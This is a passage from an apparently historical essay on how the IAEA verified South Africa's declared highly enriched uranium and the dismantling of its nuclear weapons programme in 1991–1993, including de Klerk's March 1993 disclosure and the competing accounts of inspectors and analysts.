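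In a July 1993 talk in Washington, Stumpf said that the 526 kilograms was over five times the actual discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below 105 kilograms of U-235. Cochran guessed that it was above 88, since otherwise Stumpf would have said six times, but he admitted that it could be lower. Either figure would be enough for about two weapons. The AEC said the missing U-235 was in the tails. This is quite possible, because the whole discrepancy would disappear if the tails actually averaged about 0.48 per cent U-235. But Cochran pointed out that better measurements could equally have shown a lower average and increased the discrepancy.

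The smaller items were also uncertain. Heinonen explains that inspectors could measure the uranium stuck in equipment precisely only after workers had washed it out, so the first balances relied on estimates. Thousands of drums of contaminated filters, scrap and other waste stood on a hill at Pelindaba. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, Perricos recalled that his team wanted to pick drums at random but had trouble reaching the last one in the last row, and that there were cobras and pythons. The team could make only a rough estimate of the uranium in the drums.

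### What the plant could have made

The U-235 balance had another weakness that better measurements could not fix. South Africa mined a lot of uranium, and the safeguards system did not track it through the mines. If the plant had enriched an unrecorded batch and the AEC had hidden both the HEU and the tails, the recorded quantities would still have balanced. The operators could also have fed the plant with imported low-enriched uranium to produce more HEU for the same amount of enrichment work, but the team analysed samples and found no evidence that they had.

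The IAEA also calculated how much HEU the plant could have made. The machinery could enrich only a limited amount of uranium, however much the operators had. The team had to establish when the plant was running, how much of it was working, and what it was making at the time.

The AEC said it had started up the plant's first stages at the end of 1974 and begun producing HEU in January 1978. A chemical accident stopped the plant in August 1979. It restarted in April 1980 but produced no more HEU until July 1981, because such a plant takes a long time to reach high enrichment. It made low-enriched uranium for Koeberg test fuel for about six months in 1986 and produced its last HEU in November 1989. Operators had also briefly fed it depleted uranium, and output changed as they installed better parts. The team looked most closely at periods when production had fluctuated.

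The surviving daily logs recorded which separation units were available, how much uranium went in, its enrichment, and the flow of product and tails. Technical reports written while the plant was operating described problems that had reduced output, including chemical losses specific to its process gas and construction materials. Inspectors needed these reports because they had never safeguarded such a plant. If they had assumed it always ran as designed, they would have overestimated how much HEU it had produced and might have accused the AEC of hiding the difference.

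The team went through many thousands of records and took copies of several thousand. The inspector who focused on the enrichment plant recalled in the PNNL interviews that they had to recreate fifteen years of operation with hand calculators. The IAEA reported in September 1993 that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

The IAEA also checked electricity use. Enrichment takes a lot of power, so electricity records should have revealed it if operators had logged a shutdown but secretly kept the plant running. In 1992 the IAEA found the electricity figures consistent with the other logs and with the declared production. But these figures also came from the AEC, which had them only from 1980. They did not cover the first nineteen months of HEU production, when the plant made the material for the first device. Cochran thinks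 output was low for about ten of those months, which limits how much the AEC could have hidden.

The capacity calculation is better evidence than the balance because it does not depend on subtracting one large, badly measured quantity from another. It also covers possible unrecorded feed. But the IAEA published neither the calculated capacity nor its margin of error, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra HEU the plant could have made without the inspectors noticing.

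### Old records and unmeasured tails

Both methods relied on documents that the AEC had written and kept for far longer than the five-year rule required. But a government that had hidden a weapons programme might also have forged the plant's logs, so the inspectors looked for signs of forgery.

South Africa would not let the original records leave the country, but it allowed the team to take samples. Perricos said that the IAEA gave pieces of paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink. He said that all of them reported the right dates at IAEA headquarters in Vienna, and that the IAEA had never authenticated records this way before. The IAEA's 1993 report notes that the AEC supplied specimens of original records, but it does not mention the tests.

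This is good evidence against a forgery made in 1990 or 1991, when South Africa was preparing to join the NPT. But it covers only the sheets that the laboratories examined, and it does not show whether operators recorded the truth at the time. The inspector who worked on the logs was persuaded because he came to recognise the habits of the individuals who had written them, and he did not believe that anyone could fake those. A forger would also have had to make thousands of entries on flows, equipment and power agree with one another. An operator could have written a false log much more easily in 1979 or 1985, but would have had little reason to, since South Africa had no plan to admit inspectors to the plant.

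The records were good enough for the inspectors to find mistakes in the AEC's accounts. At the semi-commercial plant, the team reconstructed operations day by day from start-up until the initial report. Von Baeckmann and colleagues write that for one period the operating logs showed far more U-235 going to the tails store than the accounts did. Samples from the stored tails confirmed the logs. The accountants had used inaccurate nominal values instead of measurements. Correcting this removed most of the discrepancy, and by 1995 the team was satisfied with that plant's material balance.

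This makes the AEC's explanation of the gap at the pilot plant more believable, since the same company had made this kind of error with tails elsewhere, but it does not prove that the pilot plant's gap had the same cause. Accounts differ on what reduced that gap. Von Baeckmann and colleagues mainly credit a new look at the records, particularly those of HEU that workers had recovered from the plant after it closed. Lieberman writes that the IAEA's safeguards managers objected to the lack of a full balance, so the South Africans had to weigh and analyse the tails, which took several years and turned up much more HEU than the team had first found. Heinonen says the agency counted HEU from the weapons programme that South Africa had not previously reported.

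The inspectors' explanation is the most credible, because they did the work and it fits the September 1993 report, which attributes the improvement to talks with AEC officials and a detailed re-examination of records. If measuring the tails took several years, it can hardly explain an improvement the IAEA had already reported by September 1993, although it may have narrowed the gap further. Lieberman presumably means U-235, since tails cannot contain HEU. Heinonen's explanation is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's finding that the initial report already included the HEU from the weapons.

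Sources give different numbers of tails cylinders. Stumpf said in 1995 that there were more than 270, while Cochran wrote that there were about 600. Lieberman repeats both numbers, and none of the three explains the difference. Perhaps the AEC moved the tails into larger cylinders after 1993, or perhaps the higher number includes cylinders from the semi-commercial plant, but I know of no document that settles it. With 370,643 kilograms of uranium in total, each cylinder would hold an average of about 1,370 kilograms if there were 270 and 620 if there were 600, and neither figure is obviously wrong. The number of cylinders does not change the balance, which depends on the total weight and average U-235 content, but it affected how many samples inspectors needed.

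### Outside estimates of the HEU

More than twenty years after the programme ended, Lieberman noted that South Africa had still not said how much weapon-grade uranium it had made. The AEC had argued that publishing the figure would harm non-proliferation because all the HEU was in one place. Cochran replied that this made little sense when everyone knew there was enough for six bombs. The IAEA could not publish the figure without the consent of its board or of the state concerned.

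Unofficial figures varied widely. In February 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* quoted an American official who thought South Africa had enriched more than 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms) of uranium. Lieberman mentions that the plant produced about 100 kilograms of HEU a year, which would total more than 900 kilograms over the months when it was making HEU.

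Cochran made the most careful public estimate of the time, though writers often misquote it. His journal article gives 735 kilograms, plus or minus 53, expressed as 90 per cent HEU. Lieberman cites the article but gives 731 kilograms, plus or minus 24, which comes from Cochran's 1993 draft in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*. In the draft, he assumed that the plant had spent eleven months on Koeberg fuel and had produced 15,000 kilograms of tails while starting up. For the article, he changed these to six months and 37,000 kilograms. The changes nearly cancelled out, but the margin of error more than doubled because he was less sure how long the plant had taken to start.

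Cochran's calculation gives 735 kilograms as the amount of HEU South Africa had on hand, although his abstract calls it the amount produced. He estimated production at 843 kilograms and then subtracted the discrepancy, so the result cannot show whether any HEU was missing. His margin of 53 kilograms covers his assumptions about start-up and reactor fuel but not the uncertainty in the tails, which makes the 843 kilograms much less certain.

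Cochran thought 735 kilograms would have been enough for twelve bombs of the type dropped on Hiroshima, but the AEC said it had barely enough for six. He suggested that the rest was less enriched than South Africa wanted for its weapons, though probably still usable in one. This is plausible because the plant's enrichment level varied, but he had no figures for individual batches. He recommended that the United States accept a South African offer to measure the tails more accurately.

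### The dispute in Washington

The American government argued over the same discrepancy. In a 1991 brief, the CIA predicted that South Africa would be reluctant to declare any HEU it had made into weapon parts, and might keep a stock of those parts. That prediction seems to have been wrong. The IAEA later audited the transfers between the AEC and Armscor and concluded that all the weapons HEU had returned to the AEC and was under safeguards.

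After the initial report, the declaration's main critics were in the Nonproliferation Center, which worked for the Director of Central Intelligence. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with them. In a March 1992 memorandum quoted by Lieberman, INR argued that nobody could firmly conclude that South Africa was cheating, because it had reportedly kept poor records of its enriched output. Richelson (2006), introducing the declassified papers in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, adds that one possibility under discussion was that South Africa had sent some of the material to another country.

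The doubts became public early in 1993. In January, on the last full day of George Bush's presidency, the White House told Congress that it had "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance with the NPT. In February the new CIA director, James Woolsey, said he had "some concerns about the accuracy" of its declaration. The State Department answered that South Africa was cooperating and that verification was complicated and took time. The Los Angeles Times quoted an official who said South Africa had given the IAEA only a range for the uranium's enrichment and had refused to be more specific. That claim is hard to believe, since the IAEA had reported in 1992 that its inspectors had verified the declared amounts of U-235.

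The CIA had good reason to be suspicious, because South Africa had lied to the American government about its programme before and was still hiding the weapons. But the agency was poorly placed to estimate how much HEU was missing. The declassified papers show that American analysts took years to work out how South Africa enriched uranium, and in the 1980s they did not know how far its bomb programme had progressed. They could hardly have calculated the plant's output more accurately than inspectors who had its daily logs. INR was right to be cautious, although its remark about poor records turned out to be true mainly of the tails.

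Neither side won the argument outright. *South Africa: Nuclear Case Closed?*, an INR paper from late 1993, criticised South Africa, in a passage Lieberman quotes, for going to "considerable lengths" to avoid admitting the military purpose of its programme. Richelson wrote in 2006 that no evidence of a false declaration had emerged since majority rule.

### "Reasonable to conclude"

In September 1992 the IAEA said only that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Over the next year its team made four more visits, largely to investigate the pilot plant's discrepancy, and greatly reduced it. The IAEA then wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the enriched uranium and tails were consistent with the feed, and that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared HEU.

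This finding is favourable but cautious. "Consistent" means that any remaining difference fell within the uncertainty the agency expected from old records, but the agency did not say how large the difference or the uncertainty was. It also did not claim to have found every kilogram, and no inspector could honestly have claimed that in 1993 because the AEC had measured the tails so badly.

Lieberman thinks even the cautious version was too strong. She is puzzled that the team reached its conclusion without a complete balance, and suggests that the poor tails records and shredded documents may have been a ruse to make the accounts just credible enough. She also asks whether the operating records were authentic and how freely former staff could talk, since many had signed secrecy agreements to protect their retirement pay.

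The IAEA ignored the AEC's yearly MUF figures because it was calculating its own U-235 balances. Lieberman misreads that decision as evidence that there was no complete balance. The shredded documents mostly concerned the weapons, and the enrichment plant's logs survived. She is right that nobody recorded the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices, but a tonne of average tails contains less than 5 kilograms of U-235, so this gap could not have hidden much. If the poor tails records were a ruse, managers would have had to start neglecting the tails in the 1970s to confuse inspectors, at a time when the government did not intend to admit any.

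The inspectors' case that the records were authentic rests on the dating of the ink and paper and the detail of the logs. They also had the transfer records and, after March 1993, could match surviving weapon parts with Armscor's log books. Secrecy agreements might have kept a former employee from volunteering information, but they could not have affected a log written in 1983. Together, this evidence makes it unlikely that South Africa hid enough HEU for several weapons. It is weaker evidence against a loss of ten or twenty kilograms, which could fall within the margin of error for the tails and waste.

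Lieberman's argument about secrecy is better supported. Because the IAEA and South Africa withheld the quantities, other governments and the public had to trust the agency's judgement of what was "reasonable". That judgement depended partly on how South Africa had behaved. Perricos said that the more transparent a country is, the more inspectors can accept, and he thought the South Africans had been very transparent. They had certainly been open with the plant's records, but when the team first used those records in 1992, the same officials were still concealing the HEU's purpose.

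## The decision to disclose in March 1993

De Klerk ended the concealment on 24 March 1993 by describing the weapons programme to a joint session of Parliament, which he had decided to call only the week before. According to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2024), most members and journalists expected news about the constitutional talks. He discussed the nuclear programme first, then covered those talks, political violence and the death penalty.

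The dismantling procedures of 1990 had provided for destroying the programme's papers, and the work was under way by 1992. De Klerk ordered the remaining papers destroyed, probably on 17 March 1993, and officials continued until 23 March, the day before he disclosed the programme. By then, according to the IAEA, most of the classified documents were gone, and the sensitive weapon parts were destroyed or damaged beyond re-use. De Klerk decided to call Parliament in the same week as the order, so he must have known before the shredding ended that inspectors would soon want to see the programme's records.

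The IAEA had advance notice of the speech, according to a CIA brief written the next day. Two members of the agency's team were already at the AEC, still working on the uranium inventory. On 25 March they made a preliminary visit to some of the main weapons facilities. Kelley calls this visit perfunctory and says it included a short briefing. (He dates it to 24 March, which must be a slip, since he also puts it on the day after the announcement.)

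### What the speech admitted, denied and offered

The speech is available as a United Nations document, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), because South Africa's ambassador asked the UN to circulate it. De Klerk said the government had planned seven nuclear devices, which it considered the minimum for testing and then maintaining a credible deterrent, and had completed six. It had never built thermonuclear weapons. The head of government had controlled the programme directly, and only ministers who needed to know were told. De Klerk had been one of them, as a former minister responsible for the AEC. He outlined the deterrence strategy and said the government had never intended to use the devices.

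De Klerk also named the auditor of the dismantling, W. L. Mouton, a professor of nuclear physics whom Stumpf later left anonymous. Mouton had to satisfy himself that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for and that all the hardware and design information was destroyed. "This has been done," de Klerk told Parliament, but some of the hardware and design information still existed.

De Klerk denied that South Africa had ever carried out a secret nuclear test. He also said it had never obtained nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country, supplied them to one, or cooperated with one on them. The first denial did not settle the argument about the 1979 flash, and the second is much harder to accept as stated.

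ISIS's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994) reports that Armscor violated sanctions by importing machine tools, furnaces and other equipment for the weapons programme, though most of these items were not on nuclear export control lists. In Sokolski's volume, Lieberman cites a leaked 1988 court judgment that revealed secret imports from Israel of tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a weapon's yield. The case involved Blaauw, a retired air force pilot who had helped transport some of the material. The Mail & Guardian reported in 1994 that Israelis had given Blaauw $1 million as a gift for his services.

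The AEC told the IAEA that it had received some tritium in 1977, but had tested only a small sample and later used the rest to make luminous light sources. ISIS thinks Armscor probably developed its devices without Israeli help, so the denial of foreign help may be true of the weapons' design. It is true of materials only if it excludes tritium that was never used in a weapon.

De Klerk promised "full information" about the past programme, although, as he pointed out, the NPT did not require it. He had approved full access for inspectors to the facilities once used for the deterrent and to their records. He did not say how much HEU South Africa had, even though he gave suspicions about the uranium stockpile as one of his reasons for speaking. Two days later, *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'* (Carlin, 1993) listed uranium stocks and foreign cooperation as the questions de Klerk had failed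 to answer.

### The pressure to speak

De Klerk's speech contains some of the best evidence that he acted under pressure. He complained that the local and foreign press kept repeating allegations about hidden uranium and covert ambitions, and that these were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign". He said the country could not afford the harm this suspicion was doing to the AEC's plans to sell high-technology products abroad. He traced the suspicion mainly to Iraq, whose secret programme had made some governments doubt that IAEA inspections worked. Iraq's example had helped to keep his government silent in 1991, when it feared confrontational inspections, but by 1993 the same example had become a reason to speak, because a favourable IAEA report no longer satisfied the critics.

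The ANC was one of those critics. It had pressed harder for the truth since late 1992, and Pabian notes that the ANC and others thought joining the NPT was not enough after the Iraqi and North Korean cases. The accusation that South Africa was building a bomb was much older, and earlier governments had denied it. *The African National Congress and Apartheid South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2020) describes how the ANC had gathered and publicised information about the country's nuclear work since the 1970s. Renfrew Christie, who spied for the ANC, used electricity records to estimate when South Africa would have enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

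By 1993 the ANC was likely to take power soon, and it could then question the officials itself. Armscor's weapons site alone had employed about 300 people by 1989, roughly half of them directly on weapons work, so an ANC government would have had plenty of witnesses. The CIA thought de Klerk wanted to settle the remaining questions before he shared power with the ANC, possibly in 1994. Kelley similarly thinks that a government expecting the end of apartheid wanted to leave a clear record and considered an independent review prudent.

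South Africa also faced pressure from abroad, including public doubts from the White House and the CIA director earlier that year. Stumpf later complained of "a lot of unnecessary international pressure" while the IAEA was checking South Africa's declaration, and he thought it could have derailed the process under different circumstances. He did not say that the pressure caused the disclosure, but he confirmed that the people running the programme felt it.

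The inspectors had the most specific reason for suspicion, which was that SAFARI-1 used little fuel compared with the amount of enriched uranium South Africa had made. ISIS says the United States supplied the reactor with about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium over ten years. It estimates that the pilot enrichment plant made about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 per cent, enough to last the reactor about forty years at the earlier rate of supply. In the PNNL interviews, Perricos likewise said that nobody makes that much highly enriched uranium just to feed such a reactor. He was relieved that South Africa disclosed its weapons program "because otherwise we would have to say it".

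This remark is clear evidence of what the inspectors believed, but weaker evidence that they were about to publish it. Perricos was speaking years later and did not mention any ultimatum to South Africa. The IAEA had suspected a weapons programme since late 1991 but had not said so in its 1992 report. The agency was also not seeking more work. Perricos remembered the announcement as badly timed, because the same few people were already dealing with Iraq and North Korea, which had just said it was leaving the NPT.

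The IAEA was finding it harder to stay silent. The Director General had to report on South Africa again in September 1993, and his team was still trying to explain the pilot plant's uranium balance. The inspectors could have confirmed the amount of HEU without saying what it was for, but member states would have drawn their own conclusions. AEC officials dealt with the inspectors constantly and almost certainly saw this.

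The CIA's brief concluded that press reports and scrutiny at home and abroad "probably forced de Klerk's hand". The agency's analysts wrote it within a day of the speech, the released text cites no inside source, and the agency's director had contributed to the scrutiny. But their conclusion matches the reason de Klerk gave in public, even though he had a strong incentive to present the announcement as a free choice.

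### How voluntary the disclosure was

De Klerk had a choice, and could probably have stayed silent for several more months, perhaps until the election. Even the CIA accepted in its brief that he had no legal duty to disclose the programme, and he could point to the IAEA's favourable report of September 1992. The United States had already lifted its nuclear sanctions, so he did not need to disclose the programme to end them.

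De Klerk could not have counted on keeping the secret much longer. If the ANC or the IAEA had revealed the programme first, they would have exposed his government's deception of the inspectors. By speaking in March 1993, he could present the weapons as a thing of the past and take credit for destroying them. The disclosure was legally voluntary, but pressure largely explains its timing.

*Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993) describes South Africa as a state that "unilaterally and voluntarily" gave up nuclear weapons. This fairly describes the dismantling, which de Klerk approved two years before any inspector arrived to check the declaration. In his speech, he called both the dismantling and the disclosure "voluntary", but the word fits the disclosure less well.

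### The shredded documents

Lieberman finds it curious that the government destroyed some 12,000 documents that could have supported its story, even though it knew it would later need the IAEA to confirm that story.

There was good reason to destroy many of the records, since drawings and test results for a working bomb would be useful to a thief or to any country that wanted one. The IAEA shared this concern and later advised South Africa to destroy the remaining drawings, photographs and parts that could reveal the design of the uranium core. Even inspectors posed some risk, because most came from countries without nuclear weapons and were not supposed to learn how to build one. Kelley, the only IAEA employee with the necessary clearance, says some people from such countries "aggressively attempted" to obtain design information.

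But the shredding also destroyed papers on design and manufacture that could have helped inspectors check how the programme had developed and whether the government's history of it was complete. The papers might also have shown what came from abroad, the weakest part of de Klerk's account. Where records were missing, outsiders could no longer tell whether the government was hiding something.

The uranium plants' operating records, the HEU transfer records and Armscor's log books all survived. Lieberman therefore overstates the loss when she writes that de Klerk ordered the destruction of all documentation relevant to the programme. Carlin likewise reported official confirmation that all the relevant papers had been shredded. A government that mainly wanted to hide uranium would have had more reason to shred the transfer records than the bomb designs.

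The government may still have wanted to hide other things. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated human rights abuses under apartheid, described a much wider destruction of state records, sanctioned by the Cabinet, in *Volume One, Chapter Eight* of its report. The commission concluded that this destruction was meant to keep the old government's secrets from the new democratic one. This does not prove that officials destroyed the nuclear papers for the same reason, since those papers were dangerous in a way that most police files were not. Either a fear of spreading weapon designs or a wish to keep secrets from the ANC would have led officials to shred them.

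The timing of the destruction is the hardest part to defend. The government could have locked the papers away, let someone with weapons clearance examine them, and destroyed them afterwards. The IAEA and South Africa did nearly the same with the records that survived. Inspectors checked them before the two sides burned them in the desert. Non-proliferation was therefore a good reason to destroy the designs eventually, but not to finish destroying them the day before the speech.

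### How much to open

De Klerk's critics mainly wanted to know whether South Africa had built a bomb and whether it was hiding uranium. He could have tried to satisfy them with much less, for instance by admitting to an early explosives project at the AEC and explaining Building 5000 and Vastrap, which the inspectors had already seen. Instead he revealed Armscor's role and the number of weapons, and opened the facilities where Armscor had built them. ISIS says that the Circle and Advena had been "essentially invisible" to foreign intelligence. The pressure on de Klerk explains why he had to say something about the HEU, but not why he disclosed these sites.

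Opening these sites served the government's interests. An admission limited to the AEC would have left the HEU metal unexplained, and an ANC government could have exposed the rest a year later. With Armscor's records, the IAEA could also confirm that the HEU had been removed from the weapons and returned to the AEC. Without them, admitting to six bombs would have worsened the suspicions about missing uranium.

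Kelley says that South Africa and the IAEA agreed in advance that inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers or ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons. Naming suppliers could have led to the prosecution of people and companies that had broken sanctions, and discussing delivery systems could have revealed conventional military capabilities. These reasons were understandable, but the restrictions and the unpublished HEU figure contradict de Klerk's assurance that "we are concealing nothing".

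De Klerk had little control over whether the programme became public, but he could largely decide how much of it inspectors saw. He gave them most of what they needed to establish that the bombs were gone and the HEU was back in storage, but withheld much of the information that would have shown who helped South Africa build the bombs.

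## Inspection of the former weapons programme by invitation, 1993

When the IAEA's team returned to South Africa in April 1993, it had a clear right to check the country's uranium but very little right to inspect the former weapons programme. The safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, and South Africa had removed all of it from the Circle in September 1991. The General Conference's resolution of that month, IAEA (1991), did not cover bomb parts or drawings either. INR noted during the visits that the agency had never had such a task before.

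### The standing invitation

The team entered under the standing invitation that Stumpf described, which covered any place and any time "within reason". Perricos, the team's leader, recalled in the PNNL interviews a South African letter granting access "anytime, anyplace to anyone". The IAEA's report of September 1993 describes the terms more narrowly and precisely. South Africa offered full access to any location associated with the former weapons programme, and the agency would request access to other places case by case.

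The difference between a promise to consider requests and a promise to grant them hardly mattered in 1993. According to Kelley, the South Africans granted every request, including visits to industrial and scientific organisations outside the programme. But a less willing government could have relied on the weaker wording to refuse requests.

Inspectors had already used the invitation in 1992 to see Vastrap and Building 5000. Von Baeckmann and colleagues recall that officials readily let them in but claimed not to know exactly what had happened there. After de Klerk's speech, the hosts explained truthfully what they were showing, which made the invitation much more useful. At the Vastrap shed where inspectors had obtained only environmental samples in 1992, the team now saw a test shaft and learned its history.

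Kelley insists that these were "transparency visits" and not inspections in the legal sense. The visitors could observe and report but had no authority to make South Africa correct anything. If the government had kept a former bomb workshop closed, it would probably have broken no agreement, and the IAEA would have had no clear violation to report to its board.

The formal alternative to an invitation was a special inspection, which implies that the IAEA suspects something. Kelley counts only two attempts by the agency to use one, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. An invitation spared both sides that kind of confrontation, which the South African government had feared since 1991. The agency stated that using the invitation did not affect its rights under the safeguards agreement.

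Minty (2005), in *Statement by A S. Minty, Governor for South Africa*, said that South Africa's offer of access "any time, any place" went beyond what even the Additional Protocol legally requires. He was defending his country's reputation, but the comparison is fair for access to places. It omits Stumpf's qualification, "within reason", and two subjects that South Africa had closed to inspectors by prior agreement.

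The IAEA wrote that the team's objectives rested both on its rights under the safeguards agreement and on South Africa's policy of transparency. It did not say which objectives rested on which, but the division is fairly clear. Inspectors could insist on proof that the HEU from the weapons was now under safeguards, but they needed South Africa's consent to handle the weapons' non-nuclear parts, read the log books or watch workers fill in a test shaft.

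### The visits of April to August

The team visited three times, from 22 April to 4 May, from 3 to 11 June and from 9 to 13 August. (Kelley lists slightly shorter visits.) About a dozen people took part each time, most of them working on the uranium accounts. Kelley estimates that examining the weapons themselves took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium. That is little more than one person working throughout the three visits, which is not much for a programme that had run for nearly two decades.

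The first meetings were tense. Most of the inspectors had spent almost two years in Iraq, where officials lied to them and obstructed them, and they expected the same in South Africa. Their hosts had watched the IAEA destroy buildings in Iraq and did not want similar treatment. Kelley recalls that each side accepted the other within a day or two. The inspectors drove ordinary rental cars and chose their own hotels.

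The inspectors' first objective was to make sure that all nuclear material from the weapons was back in peaceful use and under safeguards. They also had to find out whether South Africa had destroyed the parts and equipment made specially for weapons, and closed the laboratories and workshops or converted them to other work. They were to agree on how to disable the test shafts and see it done. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* adds that the IAEA wanted arrangements that would give early warning if anyone revived the programme.

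Another objective was to assess the "completeness and correctness" of South Africa's account of the programme's timing and scope. Inspectors normally apply these terms to a list of nuclear material. A history is harder to check because there is no equivalent of the U-235 balance to reveal omissions, so the team had to compare official papers, programme records and interviews with the people who had run the main sites. It also asked what further work Armscor had planned before de Klerk stopped the programme.

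South Africa drew up a provisional list of places connected with the programme, and the team added others. The team visited the AEC's buildings at Pelindaba, the Circle and the Advena laboratories. It also saw a high-security vault that the government had intended for nuclear weapons, in a military ammunition depot at Roedtan, and an abandoned coal mine at Witbank where the government had temporarily stored the first device. The team also went to the Somchem ammunition works in the Cape, where a few AEC employees had done early development work in 1972 and 1973, before the programme had its own buildings at Pelindaba.

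Some of the extra visits cleared sites of suspicion. At the Alkantpan firing range, the military had tested armour-piercing weapons containing depleted uranium. Some nuclear weapons research uses similar techniques, but the team found no apparent link to the programme and thought the range's instruments would not have been particularly useful to it.

Kelley describes a small test bunker near Potchefstroom as one of the few previously unknown sites the inspectors discovered. Staff from the Circle had set it up on an army artillery range in 1985 for experiments with conventional explosives. The inspectors took away a fragment of metal, and the laboratory unexpectedly found traces of HEU on it. The inspectors then questioned their hosts without revealing the result. The South Africans explained that workers had machined the metal parts for the experiments on lathes at the Circle that they had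 also used for HEU.

This explanation is persuasive, partly because the South Africans apparently gave it without knowing what they had to explain. However, Kelley can only hope that the questions were not leading. The IAEA's report lists the bunker but does not mention the HEU or identify the sites missing from South Africa's own list. It is therefore unclear whether the government had left the bunker off its list or the bunker had been unknown only to outsiders.

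The agency also used information from member states to confirm that the team had visited every site connected with the programme. An American expert had briefed the inspectors before they left, in somewhat more detail than published sources gave. But this was a weak check, because foreign intelligence had largely missed the Circle, where Armscor had built the deliverable weapons, and could have missed another site too. The programme's own papers and staff were better evidence, since a further site would have needed people, equipment and HEU from the sites the team already knew.

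### Following the HEU and the numbered parts

The AEC had made the HEU and Armscor had turned it into weapons, so both had records of the transfers between them. Armscor's dismantling records described the HEU parts in enough detail for the team to match them with the AEC's material accounts. The last shipments had taken place between 14 March and 6 September 1991. The IAEA concluded that the HEU originally supplied to Armscor for weapons was back at the AEC and under safeguards when the agreement took effect. The Circle had also processed enriched uranium into metal alloy for SAFARI-1 fuel, and an audit of those transfers gave the same result.

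Inspectors had used the U-235 balance and the capacity calculation to check how much HEU the pilot enrichment plant could have made, and they used the audit to check where the HEU had gone. If Armscor had kept the core of a weapon, the AEC's books should have shown a delivery without a matching return. To hide this, both organisations would have had to falsify their records in the same way. That was possible, since they answered to the same government and sat on the same steering committee, but it would have required more planning than leaving an undeclared ingot in a vault.

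The team could not do the same for natural and depleted uranium, which South Africa had used in experimental devices. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had recorded how much went into the weapons programme. They told the team they had regarded it as ordinary metal with little nuclear significance or financial value. Inspectors measured what Armscor had returned and found that it agreed with summary records, but they had no figure for the original deliveries. The IAEA therefore said only that it had no indication that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for. This is weak evidence that nothing was missing, although such material could not have replaced HEU in a bomb of the South African type.

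For the weapons themselves, the team relied on surviving parts and paperwork. Armscor still had damaged parts from the weapons, contrary to South Africa's assertion, reported by INR, that it had destroyed every component along with the drawings and software. Armscor also had "build-history" log books, which recorded the numbered parts that went into each completed weapon and experimental device. There were also brief handwritten lists of what workers had taken out of the deliverable weapons.

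The inspectors compared the log books with the dismantling lists, and both with the numbers on the remaining parts. Perricos remembered spending about four days in a vault cross-checking everything. The numbers agreed, which is good evidence that Armscor had built and dismantled the weapons in the log books, since someone inventing the story would have had to make numbered parts to match it.

The log books and weapon parts do not show that there were no other weapons, because Armscor could have removed those of an undeclared weapon before the inspectors arrived. Only the highly enriched uranium (HEU) accounts could rule that out, within their margin of error. The dismantling lists also had a large gap. South Africa said it had kept none for the demonstration device or for the experimental models built before the production weapons. The evidence that the demonstration device, one of the six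 devices, had been dismantled came mainly from its HEU.

Kelley says the Circle kept its manufacturing files so that outsiders such as the IAEA would have tangible proof of the programme. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Armscor's earlier work there to make the programme deniable. Officials may have changed their minds as disclosure approached, or engineers may simply have kept the files until told what to do with them.

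Kelley also writes that the weapons were kept intact at the Circle, without their HEU, in case the government wanted to restart the programme, and that the decision to take them apart came only in 1993. This would weaken de Klerk's account of the dismantling, but Kelley cites no document for it, and it conflicts with ISIS's finding that Armscor was already destroying many parts in 1992. The IAEA's report does not settle the matter because it gives no dates for the destruction of individual non-nuclear parts. Kelley adds that Mouton, the government's auditor, dealt mainly with the HEU and did not oversee the destruction of the other parts or the technical papers. If so, de Klerk gave Parliament too strong an assurance when he cited Mouton's audit of the hardware and design information.

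### Who could see the weapon designs

Most of the inspectors were citizens of countries without nuclear weapons, so they were not allowed to learn how the weapons worked. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear explosives, and the IAEA does not give its staff security clearances. But somebody had to understand what the drawings and parts were in order to check a weapons programme.

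Because Kelley had an American clearance, the IAEA and South Africa agreed that he would conduct every interview in which design details came up. A Russian contractor with a similar clearance helped him during the June visit. Colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons could examine buildings, equipment and materials that did not reveal a design. Kelley could not share design information even with the IAEA, so he left it out of the statement of findings he wrote for the Director General.

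Perricos remembered the arrangement differently. He said the South Africans would let him, as head of the team, and one person of his choice from a nuclear-weapon state see the records. But the records were in Afrikaans, which he could not read. With the permission of Hans Blix, the Director General, he took a Norwegian colleague who had lived for a long time in Mol, Belgium, and could follow Afrikaans because he knew Dutch. Kelley also mentions a Norwegian translator, but says he read political papers and government orders.

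Both accounts could be largely true if the log books that Perricos checked identified parts without showing how to make them. But Perricos thought someone could use the records to "do it all over again", so the records in the vault probably did not separate parts lists from designs as clearly as the agreement did. In both accounts, only a handful of people saw the most sensitive material.

This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the assessment of the weapons depended heavily on one American engineer, whose reasoning his employer could not fully examine. The Russian contractor provided some check on him, but only for one visit. The audit of the HEU needed no secret knowledge, so several inspectors could work on it. It was also more important than the weapons assessment for establishing whether any bomb material was missing.

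### What counted as destroyed

The team advised South Africa to destroy the remaining sensitive parts and drawings. The IAEA considered a part destroyed if nobody could still measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognise its original purpose, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one.

South Africa could always start again, because its engineers still knew how to build a bomb. The definition therefore requires only that the remains of the programme not make this any easier than starting from nothing. A piece of steel cut in two might pass or fail depending on whether welding it back together would be cheaper than making another.

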